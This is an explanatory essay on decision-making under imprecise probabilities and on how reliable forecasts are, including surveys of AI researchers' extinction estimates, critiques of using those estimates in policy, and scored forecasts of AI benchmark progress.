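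Being unable to say how likely a project is to work is different from thinking the chances are even. Suppose it does 10 units of good if it works and 10 units of harm if it backfires. Someone who is exactly 50% confident that it will work gives it an expected value of 0, so an extra benefit of 1 unit makes it worth doing. Someone whose credence runs from 40% to 70% gets expected values from −2 to 4. The extra benefit raises the range to between −1 and 5, so this person still can't say whether the project is better than nothing.

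For such cases, DiGiovanni starts from the *maximality rule*, under which people prefer one option to another only if it has the higher expected value under every probability distribution in their set. DiGiovanni admits that the ends of the range are also somewhat arbitrary, but thinks a range is less arbitrary than a single number.

### Deciding on other grounds

Chappell had argued that the only realistic alternative to rough numbers was gut feeling. DiGiovanni replied that people can also suspend judgement about the total consequences of their actions and decide on other grounds. They could follow other moral views they find partly convincing, such as the view that people have a duty to end present atrocities. They could also think more about how to make such decisions.

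This denies Grace's assumption that people always expect one strategy to do better than another on X. DiGiovanni can agree that such an expectation is an estimate. But if nobody has that expectation, X gives no reason to choose either strategy, and people who choose on other grounds aren't ignoring what they know about X.

Few of the critics in Grace's essay could use this defence. The chief executive who works on punctual meetings surely has some idea of what makes the company more valuable. DiGiovanni's argument works best when X is the welfare of everyone for the rest of time. DiGiovanni accepts that people can tell that walking blindly into a road is dangerous, and doesn't think they are clueless about the welfare of shrimp. People also have to examine the evidence on X before they can know that their ranges overlap, so a critic who stops at "X is hard to measure" doesn't yet know whether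 theirs do.

### The cost of overlapping ranges

For people who do care about all the consequences, the ranges may overlap in almost every comparison. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen compares the Against Malaria Foundation with Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Bednets save more lives, but saving lives may increase the population. A larger population might speed up invention, strain natural resources or reduce the number of wild animals, and each of these could affect the distant future. Some plausible ways of weighing these effects favour Make-a-Wish, so under the maximality rule a donor may give to either charity. DiGiovanni accepts this and suggests that the problem is the ambition to benefit everyone impartially for all time.

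In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis (2023) criticizes the rule that a comparison holds only if every distribution in the set supports it, because one extreme distribution can block a comparison that all the others support. People also usually have some sense of which distributions are more plausible. They might think the chance of rain could be 5% or 70% and still find one figure more reasonable.

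Very wide ranges also make it hard to learn. Suppose someone starts with a set of beliefs about a coin that covers every possible chance of heads. After a thousand flips the range will be as wide as before, because the set always includes some beliefs held so firmly that the flips barely change them.

Lewis would rather state a precise number and say how easily it would change. A person might give a 50% chance both that a fair coin will land heads and that it is before noon in a town they have never heard of. A few seconds online would move the second figure close to 0% or 100%, but no ordinary research would move the first. A forecaster could put the chance of a famine in South Sudan this year at 12% and add that five more hours of work would probably move the figure by 6 percentage points. Saying "10%" or "unlikely" instead would give readers less information, and rounding 12% to 10% puts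 an error of one-sixth into any later calculation.

This fits Grace's position well, because it separates the size of an estimate from how much to trust it. It also helps people decide what to investigate. Lewis thinks that if the value of bednets depends mostly on how population growth affects the distant future, donors should study that effect, even though child mortality is much easier to measure.

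DiGiovanni answers that a fragile credence is still a precise one. Saying that a number would change with more work doesn't help someone who expects to remain unable to weigh the reasons, however long they think. Lewis replies that people can make useful guesses when they know very little. In December 2017 a forecasting site asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019. Lewis said 10%, without looking into the politics of the 27 countries, and none did. Under the maximality rule, someone whose range of probabilities included 50% would have had no reason to accept an even bet against a referendum.

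Lewis reports that the typical forecaster nearly always beats chance on one-year political questions. DiGiovanni doesn't dispute that, but thinks it is very uncertain how well this success predicts skill at forecasting effects centuries from now, where nobody has a track record.

Chappell (2026) argues in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* that a precise credence could be the right one even if nobody can describe a method for reaching it. He adds that people can reasonably expect a nuclear war to be bad overall, and should be surer of that than of any argument that they can't know it. A commenter asked why anyone should trust Chappell over an equally thoughtful person whose best guess was the opposite. He replied that no neutral procedure could settle this or any other philosophical question. That may justify Chappell in keeping his own view, but it doesn't help anyone who has thought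 hard and still has no view.

### Degrees of justification

In August 2026, the EA Forum held a *Cluelessness Critiques Week* for replies to DiGiovanni's more recent work on the subject. The competition received 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett 2026, *Results*). The judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, said the essays had not significantly changed their minds, although DiGiovanni was judging criticisms of his own argument.

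Elliott Thornley won by arguing that people with imprecise credences can rule out more options than they might think. Suppose someone can't decide between two probability distributions. Option A is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, option B is worth 0 and 10, and option C is worth 4 under both. Neither A nor B beats C under both distributions. But tossing a coin to choose between A and B has an expected value of 5 under both, so the person has a reason not to choose C. Thornley would then have them choose an option that is best under at least one distribution. One judge thought this was very weak support, since the same option could be terrible under another.

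Magnus Vinding, who came joint second, wants to replace the maximality rule with degrees of preference. He imagines an action whose expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it. The maximality rule gives no reason to prefer this action to doing nothing, which Vinding finds absurd. When a range includes zero, he suggests dividing its midpoint by half its width, which gives a score between −1 and 1. Small improvements then change the score. The project with expected values from −2 to 4 scores one-third, and the extra benefit of 1 unit raises this to two-thirds.

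According to *Results*, one judge liked the idea of graded preferences but doubted they would help anyone choose, because the ends of the ranges are "hopelessly fuzzy". If the low end of the project's range could as easily be −5 as −2, its score could be −0.11 instead of 0.33, and the donor would again not know whether to fund it.

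## Whether explicit numbers help, in general and in AI forecasting

When Grace wrote about nuclear war, she had heard no evidence that intuition does better than explicit probabilities. Researchers have tested related claims by comparing precise probabilities with vague ones, and formulas with expert judgement, on questions whose answers later became known.

Any such test needs a way to score forecasts. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, it should rain on about seventy of them. But a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning can be well calibrated and still be useless. Researchers therefore often use the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, counting 1 if the event happened and 0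 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. For example, a forecast of 80% before a wet day scores 0.04, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, took 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics and rounded them into coarse categories, including the seven verbal ones that US intelligence analysts are supposed to use. Rounding made the forecasts less accurate. The loss was small for typical forecasters (about 1% of the Brier score with seven categories, by Lewis's reading) and larger for the best ones. This is evidence against rounding a number into a coarse category once somebody has one. It doesn't settle Grace's question, because everyone in the tournament had already stated a number.

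*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) reviewed 136 studies of health and human behaviour that compared experts' judgements with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, and the experts in 6% to 16%. Grace could have cited this review in 2010. But such formulas need past cases with known outcomes, which nobody has for nuclear war. The review supports combining information in a consistent way, but gives little evidence about whether making up a probability helps.

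A tournament can only use questions that get settled while it runs, and skill at one sort of question may not carry over to another. In Filan's *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, a 2021 podcast interview, Grace said she keeps a spreadsheet of predictions and is clearly better calibrated on those unrelated to her work. If a person's record doesn't carry over from predicting a doctor's diagnosis to predictions about a work deadline, a good record on elections is weak evidence of skill at forecasting human extinction.

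### Grace's surveys of AI researchers

Grace has led four surveys that ask AI researchers for rough numbers of this kind, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents who had published at six leading venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the results in a journal in October 2025 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that machines able to do every task would turn out extremely badly for humanity in the long run (for example, human extinction), and the mean was 9%. Respondents also answered one of three more direct questions about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the medians were 5% or 10%.

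The dates were much less stable. One group estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Another group estimated the same for every *occupation*, and their combined forecast reached 50% in 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the second date should have been close to the first or earlier.

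Grace and colleagues don't know why. Only the first group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The second group had first estimated when machines would be able to do four particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and had tried to think of one of the last jobs that machines would be able to do. Perhaps having a difficult job in mind led them to give later dates.

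Even the form of the question about tasks mattered. People who named the year by which the chance would reach 50% put it 17 years away, while the answers of people who gave the chance for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace told Filan she guessed that people like to put low probabilities on things. Asked about similar gaps in the 2016 survey, she said they should "undermine our confidence in them quite a lot", though an average over several wordings might still be worth something.

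### Grace's answers to her critics

Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replied to critics who think the 5% figure results from who took part. One complaint was that few people had answered the extinction questions, but about 95% of respondents answered one of the three versions, which her team had assigned at random. Another was that unworried researchers might have quit partway through, but about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. She calculates that even if the missing people were all the least worried, the medians would still be 5%.

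About 15% of roughly 20,000 researchers responded, which leaves more room for bias. Grace's team paid respondents and described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that extinction would come up. Her best evidence against such bias comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of alarm, and their median was also 5%.

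These replies give good reason to believe that AI researchers say roughly 5% when asked, but they can't show that 5% is right. Grace accepts this. She lists the inconsistency between answers to differently worded questions among the survey's main weaknesses and says there is little evidence that the forecasts are highly reliable. She defends collecting them for two reasons. The first is that the survey contradicted a common assumption that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction. The second is the argument of her 2010 essay, that "there is not an alternative to making guesses about the future". She now adds that the right response to such rough numbers is often to analyze the question urgently and more carefully, rather than to act on the exact figures.

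Grace described the 2024 results as "coming soon" in October 2025, and the AI Impacts blog had posted nothing newer by May 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a separate survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In Grace's 2023 survey, 35% said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. Opinion may well have shifted, but the two questions differ too much to measure the change.

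### Rough estimates or products of the question

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a much larger effect. When it asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it first gave examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and then asked for odds of "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The gap was similar for extinction caused by AI. Because the odds version changed the format and also added examples, it is hard to tell which change had more effect.

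Grace doubts that this undermines her results. She argues that someone whose real guess is one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and it is hard to see why they would type 5%. Many of her respondents gave 10% or more, which makes little sense as an attempt to express a tiny probability, and those who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher figures. She also knows of only one study that found the effect, and says the lower answers may be no more reliable than the higher ones.

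Her first point is weaker than it looks, because the public did get to 5% somehow. AI researchers are more used to numbers and might resist the effect, but she hasn't tested that. Her four questions about very bad outcomes were worded differently but all asked for percentages, and even their answers were not quite consistent. The median answer was 10% for the question about humans failing to control AI but 5% for the one about extinction from AI of any kind, which is the broader event and so must be at least as likely.

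Answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of Grace's question by choosing from ranges, and their median answer was 40–60%. They had chosen to attend, and more than two years had passed since Grace's survey, so the gap between the two results could have several causes.

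The 5% seems to reflect a real and widespread worry, but the format can't show how big that worry is. Most respondents probably had no number in mind until someone asked for one, as defenders of imprecise credences would expect. The figure is good evidence that many researchers don't dismiss the danger, but it doesn't help much in choosing between 5% and 0.5%, which a cost-benefit calculation would require.

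### The case against using the numbers in policy

In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data support such figures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) gave the fullest version of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept forecasting as research or as a private guide, but are concerned about its use by governments, which have to justify burdensome measures, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to the people who bear the burden. They see only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is sound.

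The first is induction from similar cases. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of other drivers in the same city. For AI, forecasters have tried comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it. They concede that no event has a perfect set of comparisons and that AI differs from cases like car insurance in degree.

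Forecasters can also deduce a probability from a theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can estimate the chance of an impact larger than any observed. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers estimate when AI will match humans from how much computation a brain does, but this method rests on shaky assumptions and doesn't address loss of control.

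That leaves subjective judgement, where the forecaster gives a number without showing how to derive it. In a months-long tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records on other questions, gave a median of 0.38%. The participants had incentives to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

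People often trust a judgement they can't check because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this doesn't work for very rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better one would score higher under a common scoring rule, and around a trillion under the Brier score.

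Those totals partly reflect the set-up. If both forecasters answered the same questions, the number of questions needed would fall from a hundred million to roughly a hundred thousand, and to about a thousand if every event also had a true probability below 1%. Overestimates of rare events can therefore sometimes be detected, but nobody has a thousand settled questions about disasters that resemble losing control of AI.

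They also suspect the published numbers are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into the field, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They set aside reasons the numbers might be too low because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and someone who thinks the danger is real could put the burden elsewhere.

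The essay concludes that governments should ignore surveys that simply average researchers' answers, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. But it also says that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk, which Grace would surely call an implicit estimate. One reader replied that uncertainty applies in both directions. Another objected that a government needs to know how much a particular law would change the risk, which even a better forecast of the overall probability of extinction wouldn't show.

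### Hickman's reply

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, answered that words like "negligible" are forecasts too, and that readers interpret them very differently. She also argued that a forecast can be useful without a clear set of past cases. In December 2021, Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% within days and 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion began on 24 February. Some commentators were still writing at that point that Russia would not invade.

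The Ukraine question was resolved within weeks, so it does little to address the point about rare events. Hickman's better argument is that the exact probability of extinction matters less than what would change it. Two people who disagree can say which events would make them more worried, and others can watch for those events and see who keeps being surprised.

Explicit numbers can expose inconsistent beliefs, as one of Grace's examples unintentionally shows. She imagines a reader who puts extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1% chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, this reader might raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand. Those figures can't all be right, because a 1% chance of an attack followed by a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction already makes one in 100,000, ten times the reader's original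 estimate. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the reader had gone from "negligible" to "a bit worrying".

### Forecasts that came due

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones because people can check them, so they and Hickman largely agree on this point. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed how accurately 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. The first five rows below cover tests of AI systems.

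| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts' baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
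| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters did well on most of the tests and badly on revenue. Because they had written down figures, and some had given reasons, Epoch AI could look for the cause. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from underestimating growth.

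The same forecasters gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating from medium to high for its models' potential to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it, but the forecast isn't clearly a mistake, since events with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten.

In this case, people who expected machines to do every task by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. The short-term results therefore didn't show whose view of AI to trust, which Hickman had hoped they would.

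A panel of experts made a worse error at the end of 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a difficult programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together solved three of them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it sounds, but AI had still taken only weeks to reach the score the experts expected by the end of 2030.

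If the experts had said that hard programming problems would "remain challenging for some years", they could have kept defending that claim. Because they gave a percentage and a date, anyone could see how wrong they were. Stating the number didn't make the forecast more accurate, though. The Forecasting Research Institute had already reported in September 2025 that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other tests. The benefit comes later, if people use the error to correct their next forecast.

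*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the panel's newest timelines, from April and May 2026. The median expert gives an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that AI can outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. If that happens, the median expert expects it by 2050, and superforecasters expect it by 2047. It may be decades before anyone can score that forecast. The panel also predicted the longest software task that AI could complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a model that managed 3 hours and 6 minutes.
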